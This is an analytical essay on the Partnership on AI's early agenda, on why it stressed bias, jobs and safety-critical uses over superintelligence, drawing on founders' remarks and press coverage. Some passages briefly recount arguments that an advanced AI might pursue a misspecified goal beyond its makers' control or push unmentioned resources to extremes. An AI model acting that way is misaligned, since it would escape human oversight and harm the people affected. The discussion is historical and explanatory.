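# Near-Term Ethics and Long-Term Safety in the Partnership on AI's Early Agenda

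## How the Partnership on AI began

The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, known as the Partnership on AI, is a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI and recommends good practice to people who build and use it. Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016. Its early agenda covered fairness, jobs, cooperation between people and AI systems, and the use of AI in places such as hospitals and roads, where failures can be fatal. The agenda did not explicitly include superintelligence or human extinction, although prominent people had been warning about both for two years.

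There are at least four possible explanations for that emphasis. The founders may have wanted to calm fears of superintelligent machines, or they may have thought that harms already under way deserved attention first. They may have believed that the agenda covered the safety of future systems in different terms. Or the companies may have hoped to avoid regulation. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of what AI researchers were arguing about at the time, who set up and funded the organisation, and what rules governed it.

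### The argument over AI risk, 2014 to 2016

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI systems far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Bostrom argued that such a system might pursue a badly chosen goal in ways its makers could no longer stop. That would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

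Better-known people took up the warning within months. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). In a longer extract posted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*), Musk also leaned towards some national or international regulation. That December, Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). He reasoned that an AI system could redesign itself faster and faster, while people were limited by slow biological evolution (AFP, 2014, *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race*).

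Researchers then expressed the concern more soberly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015 and afterwards issued an open letter on AI research. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) is dated 11 January and reports more than 70 signatories at that point; thousands more signed later. On 15 January Musk announced a $10 million gift for research along the lines of the letter, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

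The letter is much milder than earlier warnings. Its central demand, in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Researchers now call this problem alignment: making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people want or value. The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not occur in the letter, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. The signatories included Bostrom, Musk and Hawking, as well as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Francesca Rossi, then an academic. The last four were on stage when the Partnership launched twenty months later. The version that Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015) published in *AI Magazine* under the same title has ten listed authors, including Horvitz,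 Rossi and Suleyman.

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, was another signatory. In September 2016 he published an article arguing that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wanted research on controlling AI systems, but not a reliable guide to their views on extinction.

By 2016, there was also a growing list of failures by AI systems already in use. WRVO's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an NPR report, mentioned accusations of racism and sexism against Google's advertising algorithms, and the death of a Tesla driver whose autopilot failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why tech giants are forming an AI coalition* described Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations and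 began posting offensive messages in less than a day. Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, told NPR that bias was hard to avoid because a learning algorithm finds whatever patterns are in its data, including stereotypes. Specialists had always known this, but Kambhampati said such programs were now making important decisions about people's daily lives.

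Some critics thought the two sets of worries competed for attention. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, wrote in the New York Times in 2016 that fear of existential risk was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Bostrom and others, by contrast, held that the risks from advanced AI dwarfed the rest.

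### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

People usually describe this as a split between near-term ethics and long-term safety. Near-term ethics is work on harms from AI systems already in use or close to it, such as bias, opacity, job loss and surveillance. Long-term safety is work on keeping much more capable future systems under control and acting as people intend.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are useful but a little misleading. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers had used them for four different distinctions: how capable the AI system is, when its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and a single problem can fall near one end of one scale and near the opposite end of another.

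One of their examples concerns algorithms of the kind already in use, whose unfair decisions might build up into an inequality that lasts a very long time and that nobody can reverse. On the four scales it comes out roughly like this:

| Dimension | Usual "near-term" sense | Usual "long-term" sense | Lasting inequality from today's algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | Current systems | Much more advanced systems | Current systems |
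| Impacts | Now or very soon | Far in the future | Starting now, lasting very long |
| Certainty | Fairly well understood | Speculative | Bias visible today, its distant effects a matter of conjecture |
| Extremity | Harms of any size | Very large harms, up to extinction | Possibly very large, short of extinction |

Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers who sort themselves into near-term and long-term camps overlook problems that fit neither label, and that members of each camp misread the other. Their example is an article in which Etzioni used survey data to suggest that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was over how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem already.

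They also point out that people concentrate on current systems for different reasons. Some think we owe more to people alive today, or to those who are worst off. Others expect advanced AI to be very far away, or too hard to predict for work on it to be useful, and others consider today's problems as grave as any to come. An agenda devoted to current systems is compatible with all of these beliefs, so its wording alone doesn't show which of them the Partnership's founders held.

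### From private talks to a public launch

The companies had been talking for some time before they announced anything. Guruduth Banavar, IBM's vice president for cognitive computing and another signatory of the 2015 letter, told NPR that they had talked informally "for many years". eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) reported that research scientists at the five companies had talked over the previous year or so, and that the idea of a joint nonprofit came up early in 2016. *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI* (Hager, 2016) quoted a statement by Horvitz, who likewise described "early discussions among colleagues" that grew into something larger. By these accounts the project started with researchers, though Banavar and Horvitz were insiders and had reason to prefer that version.

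The fullest outside account from before the launch is a New York Times article of 1 September 2016, available as Stanford University's *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. It relies largely on unnamed sources, including four people involved in creating the group. The companies had not yet agreed on a name or settled a programme. They were circulating a memorandum with a tentative plan to go public in mid-September, and were discussing the effects of AI on jobs, transport and warfare. A person briefed by the organisers said the group was modelled on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and non-governmental organisations work together on freedom of expression and privacy. If this one anonymous source is right, the founders planned to include outside groups from the beginning, rather than deciding to do so after critics complained.

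The same article mentions an unresolved difficulty. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, had asked to take part separately from its parent, for reasons nobody explained. DeepMind had some history of seeking its own arrangements on ethics. As part of the purchase, Google had promised to form an AI ethics board, but two and a half years later The Guardian's *'Partnership on AI' formed by Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft* (2016) could not establish who sat on it or whether it had ever met. Suleyman told the newspaper that the Partnership would complement that board, not replace it.

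The arrangement between Google and DeepMind looks like a compromise. Each had a representative among the founders, but according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, they share one board seat, which rotates between them each year. Journalists were confused about the arrangement on the day. The Guardian first wrote that Google was taking part explicitly through DeepMind, then within about eleven hours changed this to say that Google's involvement was "led by" DeepMind.

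The Partnership launched at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), DeepMind co-founder Suleyman presented it as a forum for open discussion of the benefits and challenges of AI. Horvitz and Suleyman became interim co-chairs. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) lists the other company representatives as Rossi for IBM, LeCun for Facebook, Ralf Herbrich for Amazon and Greg Corrado for Google.

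Several of these people had been involved in the debate about superintelligence. Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* noted that Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, had organised a study around 2009, as president of AAAI, in which AI researchers assessed how likely superintelligence was. Rossi sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain why the agenda did not name the subject. When NPR's reporter asked Banavar about the time horizon, he said that the group hoped to last but that its goals were near-term.

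Bostrom welcomed the new organisation too, calling it "encouraging" that the industry was creating a place to discuss responsible innovation. Two obvious candidates, Apple and OpenAI, had not joined. Apple was still in talks, although the Partnership has since sometimes listed it as a founder. OpenAI was a research laboratory backed by Musk, with $1 billion in pledged funding. Its co-founder Greg Brockman responded warmly to the launch and said he hoped nonprofits would become "first-class members".

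### Board, money and powers

Brockman's remark touched on the main promise in the founders' press release (reprinted in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices*, 2016), that corporate and non-corporate members would have equal representation on the board. Parloff's *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (2016) reported plans for a ten-member board, with one seat for each of the five companies and the rest for people from universities and nonprofits. According to MediaPost's *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft Announce AI Partnership*, which drew on the new website, an executive director would run the organisation day to day, and the board would commission its projects and working groups.

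In a multistakeholder organisation, companies, nonprofits and academics share both membership and governance, so that people who are affected by a technology, or who study its effects, have a say alongside the firms that sell it. In September 2016 the Partnership on AI still only planned to work this way. Its board was incomplete, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* dates the change to 2017, when six nonprofit directors joined. By then the founders had already published the organisation's tenets, a set of eight commitments, on its website. The companies wrote the tenets, though outsiders may well have commented on drafts.

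Each founder also promised money and research staff or facilities, and Xconomy reported that the companies had pledged an undisclosed sum over several years. Horvitz nevertheless expected the Partnership to be "fiercely independent", and pointed to the balanced board as the safeguard. The board did offer some protection, since company directors without a majority could not vote a project down on their own. But it had less control over whether a company renewed its funding, and because the sum was undisclosed, outsiders could not tell how much the organisation would lose if a founder left.

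The Partnership could hold meetings, carry out research, publish it under an open licence and recommend good practice, but it could not compel anyone, including its own members. The founders said they did not intend it to lobby governments. Statt, in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*, noted that one of the tenets opposed uses of AI that would violate international human rights conventions, and wondered how the group could stop a member from taking on military or police contracts. Horvitz, Suleyman and the other representatives answered that the Partnership was not a regulator. "We're really not here to serve those kinds of functions," Suleyman said; the members had come to learn from one another and to be open about where they were struggling. Banavar likewise told NPR that the group's work would not prevent rogue uses of AI, but he hoped it would at least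 be included in the courses that train new researchers.

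## What the founding documents say about safety

The Partnership could only publish, hold meetings and persuade, so its written commitments are the best guide to what its members had agreed. The three main texts are the tenets, a list of goals, and the thematic pillars, the subject areas into which the Partnership divided its work. The founders published the tenets and goals at the launch. The pillars came months later, probably after outsiders had joined the board, so they are weaker evidence of what the five companies wanted in September 2016.

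The fullest early copy of the launch website is Partnership on AI's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which a Spanish-language blog reposted that October. It contains the press release, answers to common questions, three goals, a mission statement and the tenets, but no pillars.

### The eight tenets

A short preamble expresses the hope that AI will help with climate change, food, inequality, health and education. The tenets follow, here in shortened form:

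1. AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible.
2. Members will educate the public, listen to it and ask for comments on the Partnership's focus.
3. Members will support open research and discussion on the ethical, social, economic and legal effects of AI.
4. People who develop AI must engage with a broad range of stakeholders and answer to them.
5. Businesses will have representatives, so that the Partnership understands the concerns of particular industries.
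6. Members will maximise the benefits of AI and address its "potential challenges". They will protect privacy and security, respect the interests of everyone whom AI may affect, keep researchers socially responsible, make the technology robust and reliable, and oppose uses that would violate international conventions or human rights.
7. People should be able to understand and interpret how AI systems operate.
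8. AI scientists and engineers should cooperate, trust each other and be open.

Five of the eight tenets (the second to the fifth, and the last) are about how members should deal with the public, business and one another. The word "safety" does not occur in any of the eight. The closest is a clause in the sixth, which commits members to AI that is "robust, reliable, trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints". A robust system keeps working when conditions differ from those its designers tested. "Secure constraints" is less clear, and the founders didn't define it. It could mean protection against hackers or limits that a very capable system cannot get around.

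The seventh tenet has a similar ambiguity. Researchers who worry about advanced AI want to interpret systems so that they can catch dangerous behaviour before it happens. The founders gave a more modest reason, "explaining the technology".

Xconomy compared the tenets to the Hippocratic Oath and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, citing the promise to promote technologies that "do no harm". The parallel with Asimov is loose, since his fictional laws bind robots, while the tenets bind the people who build and sell AI.

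The tenets have hardly changed since. Lyons (2018), then the Partnership's executive director, gave Congress the same eight in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*. Partnership on AI's later web page, *Tenets*, differs mainly in its opening words, where members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" the tenets that the Partnership "shares" in the 2016 text. New members evidently accepted the founders' text largely unchanged.

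### Who reviewed the wording

The main account of the drafting comes from Horvitz, who spoke to Xconomy in the week of the launch. He said he had felt free to make decisions on Microsoft's behalf, but as drafts went back and forth, he noticed that the companies did not all check the text in the same way. "You had the sense that there was some legal review going on," he said, about what the words might mean for business. He said he didn't think anybody felt the final wording was a compromise.

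Horvitz was giving an impression, and he named no company and no phrase that lawyers had changed. As interim co-chair, he also had reason to describe the group as contented. His account makes it likely that somebody checked the tenets for commercial risk, as one would expect when five large companies sign a public statement. It does not show that anyone removed a passage on long-term safety, or that such a passage ever existed. A company lawyer would probably have worried at least as much about the fourth tenet's promise to be "accountable to a broad range of stakeholders", and that promise stayed in.

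### How the goals changed

The Partnership launched with three goals: to support best practices, to provide an open platform for discussion, and to advance public understanding. Under the first goal, the founders listed ethics, fairness, inclusivity, transparency, interoperability, privacy, collaboration between people and AI systems, and, last, the "trustworthiness, reliability, and robustness of the technology". A second copy of the text, which the education blog Learning Ecosystems labelled September 2016, has the same wording.

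These goals do not include the word "safety", but the founders used it elsewhere on the launch site. The copy of Partnership on AI shows that they listed it right after ethics among the issues they meant to address. In the mission statement, they also offered to pay for independent studies of "ethics, safety, fairness, inclusiveness, trust, and robustness".

The same pages suggest that the founders were thinking mostly of products. They attributed the timing of the launch to a surge in "real-world applications of AI" and planned working groups for sectors such as healthcare and transport. "Trustworthiness" also had a commercial side. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's representative, hoped that the Partnership would "improve customer trust" (quoted in Fortune, 2016).

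The goals had changed by April 2017. *Partnership on AI*, a document from that month with an introductory letter by Horvitz and Suleyman, lists a fourth goal, which is to encourage ambitious uses of AI for the benefit of society. The first goal is also longer and now covers best practices in "research, development, testing, and fielding" (putting a system into use). "Explanation", "security" and "values" are new in its list of subjects, which ends with "trustworthiness, reliability, containment, safety, and robustness".

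The goals also include the term "containment" but don't define it. In writing about advanced AI, it usually means keeping a system in a restricted environment, such as a computer with no network connection, so that it cannot act on the outside world without permission. Bostrom discussed such methods in *Superintelligence*. But engineers also talk about containing a fault or a security breach in ordinary software, and it is unclear from the goals which sense the Partnership intended.

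The Partnership had rewritten its goals by mid-May 2017 at the latest. iClarified's *Apple Joins Partnership on AI as Founding Member* (2017) still gave the three original goals in their original wording when Apple joined on 27 January. The April copy is on a blog, and blog dates are not always reliable. But on 16 May Data & Society, a research institute that was joining the Partnership, described the Partnership's goals in terms that match the new version, including the fourth goal and the phrase "development, testing, and fielding". The words "containment" and "safety" are also in the copy that Lyons gave Congress in April 2018, and they remain on the current website, in Partnership on AI's *Our Goals*.

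The board changed in the same period. TechNewsWorld reported that the six nonprofit directors the Partnership named in January included Dario Amodei of OpenAI. The enlarged board first met on 3 February. The order of events does not show who asked for the extra words. The new directors may well have, but Horvitz, Rossi and Suleyman had all signed the 2015 letter on robust AI and could have proposed the same words themselves. The Partnership was also rewriting the whole goal at the time, not just inserting two terms.

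In their letter in the April copy, co-chairs Horvitz and Suleyman put "safety and trustworthiness" first among the concerns that AI had raised. They used "long-term" only once, for "the long-term dream of mastering the computational science of intelligence". They presented that dream as an opportunity and did not connect it with any particular danger.

### When the pillars appeared

The pillars contain the most suggestive language on safety, but they were not part of the launch. The October 2016 copy of the website does not include them. On 3 February 2017, the Partnership had yet to announce its initial programme of research, according to The Sociable's *Partnership on AI holds 1st board meeting, research activities to be announced* (2017). The April copy also lacks the pillars, although the blogger may have left out a page.

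The first firm date for the pillars is 16 May 2017, when the Partnership announced a large group of new members and Data & Society listed seven pillars. eBay's *Partnership on AI Strengthens its Network of Partners and Announce First Initiatives* reproduces the Partnership's own announcement, which refers to challenges "described in our core Thematic Pillars", so some description of them already existed. The Partnership most likely published the pillars between early February and mid-May. This fits with Lyons's testimony to Congress that the pillars had grown out of the goals and tenets.

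The seventh pillar on the May list was "Special Initiatives". Later versions have only six pillars. The 2018 testimony follows the sixth with an invitation for projects "beyond the specified thematic pillars" that fit the tenets, which is probably what became of the seventh. The table uses the May list and the six descriptions in Partnership on AI's *About Us*, a later page from its website. The time scales are inferred from the examples because none of the descriptions gives a date.

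| Pillar | Main examples | Time scale they imply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-Critical AI | Healthcare and transport | Systems in use or close to it |
| Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI | Biased data in medicine, criminal justice and education | Systems in use |
| AI, Labor, and the Economy | Lost jobs, new kinds of work, sharing of wealth | Already beginning, with no end point |
| Collaborations Between People and AI Systems | Help for doctors with diagnosis and for drivers in avoiding crashes | Mostly systems in use; one research topic has no time limit |
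| Social and Societal Influences of AI | Privacy, democracy, human rights, manipulation of opinion | Systems in use, with effects that may build up slowly |
| AI and Social Good | Education, housing, public health, sustainability | From quick results to distant "moonshots" |
| Special Initiatives | None | Open |

Almost all the examples are things that AI systems were doing in 2017 or that companies expected them to do soon. The most distant prospects are the benefits described in the pillar on social good.

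### The safety-critical pillar, line by line

Partnership on AI describes this pillar in four sentences. The first is about AI's potential to improve outcomes and reduce costs in "such safety-critical areas as healthcare and transportation". These are examples, so a power station would presumably count too. The second expresses the hope that pattern recognition, automated decision making and robotic systems will prevent "thousands of needless deaths", meaning deaths that already happen without AI, such as those from road accidents. These first two sentences present AI only as a way of making people safer.

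The third sentence is about the risks. Where AI tools "supplement or replace human decision-making", the Partnership wanted to be sure they were "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people whom their actions influence. This covers much more than hospitals and roads. It sets no upper limit on how capable the system is, so it includes a future system that made most of a government's decisions. It also covers everyone affected, not just the customer. With a self-driving car, that includes pedestrians as well as passengers. Their preferences may conflict, and the description offers no way to decide between them.

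Among the founders, "aligned" also had a more ordinary meaning than it has in alignment research. When Horvitz talked to Xconomy about the ethical trade-offs built into a self-driving car, he asked whether people could "change them to align with their own ethical sense". He was talking about a car that reveals its priorities and lets its owner adjust them, rather than about controlling a superintelligence.

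The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, quoted the third sentence when it joined in May 2017, and chose this pillar for its own work. The sentence therefore existed by then. The quotation also suggests that the wording appealed to people concerned about advanced AI, though it is not evidence of what the drafters had in mind.

In the fourth sentence, the Partnership promises studies and best practices "around the fielding of AI in safety-critical application areas". This promise is narrower than the concern before it, and on a strict reading would exclude research on controlling systems that nobody can build yet. In practice the Partnership read it more broadly, since the working group that met under this pillar in 2018 mentioned longer-term needs as well as urgent questions, according to Partnership on AI's *“Safety-Critical AI” Working Group launches in San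 Francisco*.

The fourth sentence is also harder to date than the third. Lyons left it out of her version for Congress, but she omitted similar closing promises from two other pillars, so she may just have been shortening the text.

### Uncertainty about human goals

The pillar on collaboration contains another idea with a counterpart in alignment research. Most of the description is about helping doctors and drivers, but it ends with a list of research topics: showing people how an AI system understands a situation and how confident it is, dividing work between people and machines, and enabling AI systems to work with people to "resolve uncertainties about human goals".

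Alignment researchers argue roughly that designers cannwrite down everything people care about, so a system that treats an incomplete instruction as complete may pursue it at the expense of whatever they left out. On this view, a system that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them, observe their choices and accept correction, because each gives it information about the real goal. Stuart Russell at Berkeley is the best-known advocate of this approach. Berkeley Science Review's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2020) likewise traces the beginnings of a theory of "provably beneficial" AI to the understanding of human preferences.

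Since the 1990s, Horvitz had worked on software assistants that estimate what a user is trying to do and ask when the estimate is too uncertain, so the idea did not originate with fears about advanced AI. A navigation system resolves uncertainty about a human goal when it asks a driver whether to take the fastest route or avoid tolls. The phrase could describe research on office software or superintelligence equally well, but the examples around it suggest office software.

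### What the texts leave out

The tenets, goals and pillars do not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "existential risk". They also contain nothing about general AI, meaning a system that could match people across most tasks, or about losing control of AI. Yet Horvitz and Ethan Fast, a Stanford student, had just studied thirty years of New York Times articles, and Xconomy reported their finding that concern about loss of control had grown.

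A later FAQ page from the Partnership on AI includes a question about the "biggest risks" of AI. The answer repeats the co-chairs' list of safety, trustworthiness, fairness, transparency and influence on society, and adds that the pillars cover "some of the greatest risks and opportunities", which leaves room for others.

Such omissions were common in documents of this kind. Thilo Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), reviewed a set of AI ethics guidelines and found that none discussed existential threats or a malevolent general AI. But by the time its pillars appeared, the Partnership had respectable examples of how to raise the subject calmly. Two weeks after the Partnership's launch, the White House published a report on the future of AI that discussed general AI and recommended research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". *White House submissions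 and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the control of advanced AI, called the report "very promising". The Asilomar principles, which researchers agreed at a conference in California in January 2017, mention existential risks by name. The Partnership's pillars do not, although several of them closely followed those principles, according to Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017).

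The founders also left out some near-term subjects. The New York Times had reported before the launch that the organisers were discussing AI in warfare, yet the tenets, goals and pillars don't mention weapons or surveillance. At most, the tenet on human rights and international conventions covers them indirectly. The absence of a subject is therefore not good evidence that the founders considered it speculative or remote.

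Several passages would nevertheless have allowed work on advanced AI, including the reference to "containment" and the broad third sentence of the safety-critical pillar. The mission statement also provides for material on the "current and future likely trajectories" of AI research, which could include forecasts of very capable systems. The paragraph on projects outside the pillars is even more permissive. Under these texts, the Partnership could have funded a study of how to control a superintelligence, but its members had not committed to doing so.

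## The case that it was a reply to fears of superintelligence

One explanation for the missing commitment is that the founders thought the public was already too frightened of superintelligent machines. On this reading, the companies met a debate about human extinction by starting another one, about bias, jobs and self-driving cars. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The founders thought public fear of advanced AI was exaggerated.
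2. They formed the Partnership partly because of that.
3. They left the feared subject out of its agenda.
4. Near-term ethics was therefore the industry's answer to the fear.

The omission is plain from the tenets, goals and pillars. The rest of the case depends on what the founders said before the launch and on the day, and on how reliably reporters described the founders' purpose.

### What the founders thought of the warnings

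The most direct evidence is a remark by Horvitz, a co-chair of the Partnership. According to Statt, who covered the launch for The Verge, Horvitz said that recent hyperbole about the threats from AI amounted to an "echo chamber of anxiety" and was one factor that pushed him and his colleagues to form the nonprofit. If Statt paraphrased him fairly, Horvitz thought the fear was exaggerated and helped form the Partnership partly in response to it.

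It is less clear which fear he meant. Only the four quoted words are certainly Horvitz's, and Statt's article mentions worries including automated work, opaque systems and biased algorithms, but not superintelligence or extinction. Horvitz probably still had Musk and Hawking in mind, because their warnings were the most famous of the previous two years. In a 2017 editorial for *Science*, *AI People and Society*, he described fears of superintelligence and loss of control as "echoing themes from age-old stories".

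Suleyman had been blunter well before the launch. The Wall Street Journal's *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* quoted him in June 2015 as saying that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and had "completely overshadowed the debate". He expected people to direct AI as a very powerful tool and limit its capabilities, as they do with washing machines and tractors. This assumes people could keep such control, which Bostrom disputed. According to Business Insider's *Google*, Suleyman was speaking at a Bloomberg conference, where he also spent several minutes on slides about impending natural disasters, which he considered more urgent.

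The Journal's opening sentence made Suleyman sound harsher than he was. The Journal wrote that Google's researchers dismissed anyone who talks about AI destroying humanity as "preposterous". In the full quotation, Suleyman used that word to describe discussions of machine consciousness and robot rights.

LeCun made similar remarks over several years. In February 2016 he wrote on Facebook that an "AI Apocalypse" was extremely unlikely, and that any risk of one was at least a few decades away. He thought it would take a string of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. City AM's *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* quoted some of the answers he gave on Quora that summer. He did not call the danger impossible, but said "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He reasoned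 that people know intelligence only from other people, so they expect a clever machine to share the human wish to dominate, but a machine would have that wish only if somebody built it in. In April 2017, when the Partnership was already running, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported that he was still saying researchers were "certainly far from superhuman AI".

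In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016), a former head of MIRI, answered the Facebook post by pointing out that Bostrom and others also expected the danger to be decades off, so LeCun was not disagreeing with them about timing. They were worried about incomplete instructions rather than malevolent machines, and Muehlhauser quoted Stuart Russell's mathematical version of this worry. Suppose a system controls *n* quantities, and its goal depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. Nothing in the goal keeps the other quantities at sensible values, and the system will often push them to extremes if this helps with the goal even slightly. A system told to maximise a factory's output, for example, might use up a town's water supply, without any wish to dominate, because nobody had included water in the goal.

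LeCun's remarks are good evidence of his opinion, then, even though he was partly arguing against a fear that the leading worriers did not hold. He is unlikely to have adopted the opinion to suit the Partnership, because he held it before the launch and for years afterwards. According to TechSpot, he eventually called the idea of an existential threat "complete B.S."

Suleyman's later record is more mixed. *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'* (Confino, 2023) quotes him in its title and reports his view that there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss. But Suleyman had also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in reply to *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?* (Leong, 2023).

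Three of the founders' six representatives therefore thought at least some of the public alarm was overdone. Rossi, Herbrich and Corrado seem to have made no comparable remarks, and Rossi was advising the Future of Life Institute at the time. "The founders" is therefore too broad for the first premise, although the three sceptics included both co-chairs.

Senior people at Google took the same position. Three months before the launch, Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, published *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The article compared the fear of AI to early fears of electricity and the Kodak camera, which it said had faded once millions of people had the technologies and once their makers "developed openly and collaboratively". It did not mention the Partnership,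 and Schmidt and Thrun may not have been thinking of it. But shortly before Google joined an open collaboration, Schmidt was arguing publicly that open collaboration makes people less afraid of a technology. John Giannandrea, Google's head of AI, was still making the case a year later. Fortune (2017) quoted him as "definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse" and as calling the leap to superhuman intelligence "borderline irresponsible".

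### How reporters described the purpose

Much of the launch coverage supports this reading. The Verge put "pacify fears about AI" in its headline. The New York Times story of 28 September, which New Savanna's *High tech partnership to ease public anxiety about computers and robots* (2016) excerpted, described the alliance as a way "to ease public fears" of machines that were starting to think on their own. Quartz's *Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft created a partnership* described calming fears as a large part of the group's mission and listed three of them: that AI would wipe out whole industries' jobs, that it would enrich only the people who control it, and that someone would accidentally create a superintelligence bent on world domination. TechSpot mentioned fears of Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

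None of these outlets attributed the purpose to a named founder. Parloff, writing for Fortune, wrote only that the Partnership "appears to be aimed, at least in part" at defusing public concerns. He treated job losses as a rational fear and robot rule as an irrational or at least premature one, along with the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines of superhuman intelligence start improving themselves without human oversight. This division closely matches the agenda, since the founders took up jobs and ignored the singularity. But the division was Parloff's own, and he did not report that anyone at the five companies had made it.

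The same problem affects the most quoted sentence from before the launch. John Markoff wrote in the New York Times on 1 September that science fiction had focused on the existential threat, while the companies' researchers were discussing "more tangible issues" (copy at Stanford University). Markoff had four sources involved in creating the group, so the list of issues probably came from them, but the contrast with science fiction may not have. More than a year earlier, *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff 2015), in the same newspaper, had begun with film robots and the warnings of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. Markoff seems to have already been using the contrast to introduce AI to newspaper readers.

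Other outlets understood the same announcement in the opposite way. The headline of Trusted Reviews' *Google, Facebook, Amazon team up to stop AI destroying us all* treats the danger as real and the companies as dealing with it. In January 2017, AFP's *Apple joins group devoted to keeping AI nice* described the Partnership as an alliance "devoted to making sure smart machines don't turn against humanity". The conflicting accounts can't all be right about what the founders wanted, and a headline written to attract readers is a poor basis for choosing between them.

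NPR came closer to a statement from the organisers when it listed "helping to diffuse fears and misperceptions" about AI among the group's goals. The reporter had interviewed Banavar of IBM and may well have been paraphrasing him. "Misperceptions" suggests that the group thought some of the fears were mistaken, though it is again unclear which ones.

The founders did not state this purpose in their own publications. Suleyman's announcement for DeepMind was about public understanding and difficult ethical questions. The press release, as quoted by Hager, gave the objective as addressing "opportunities and challenges" with AI. Horvitz and Suleyman's joint letter called people's questions about jobs "understandable", a word they would be unlikely to use for a panic. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) described the founding as a way to bring companies, academics and civil society together,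 and did not mention anxiety. This counts only slightly against the reading, because companies seldom announce that they have founded something to calm their customers, and "advancing public understanding" could be a polite phrase for doing that.

### From a motive to an agenda

Horvitz's remark and NPR's report make it reasonable to accept that calming exaggerated fears was one motive. But the conclusion also requires that the founders chose near-term subjects, and left out superintelligence, to calm people.

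Their treatment of jobs is a problem for that view. In October 2016 Suleyman said that AI was still decades away from replacing human workers on a large scale, according to Fortune (2016), so he thought this fear was premature too. The Christian Science Monitor even interpreted the Partnership's purpose as countering fears about AI replacing people at work and at home. Yet the agenda included AI's effect on jobs from the start. A founder could therefore think a fear was exaggerated and still want the Partnership to study its subject, so the desire to reassure people does not by itself explain why superintelligence was missing.

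Defenders of this reading have a good reply, based on Suleyman's complaint in 2015 that existential risk had overshadowed everything else. Someone who believes this will not want to publish a rebuttal, which would keep the subject in the news. It makes more sense to get people talking about other things. This also explains why the founders stayed silent about superintelligence. An organisation that wanted to reassure people directly would presumably have published reasons for thinking superintelligence remote, and the launch website contained none.

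But we would also expect people who sincerely thought present harms were more important to change the subject. Both motives lead to the same agenda, and the word "distraction" fits both. Suleyman may have had both without distinguishing between them.

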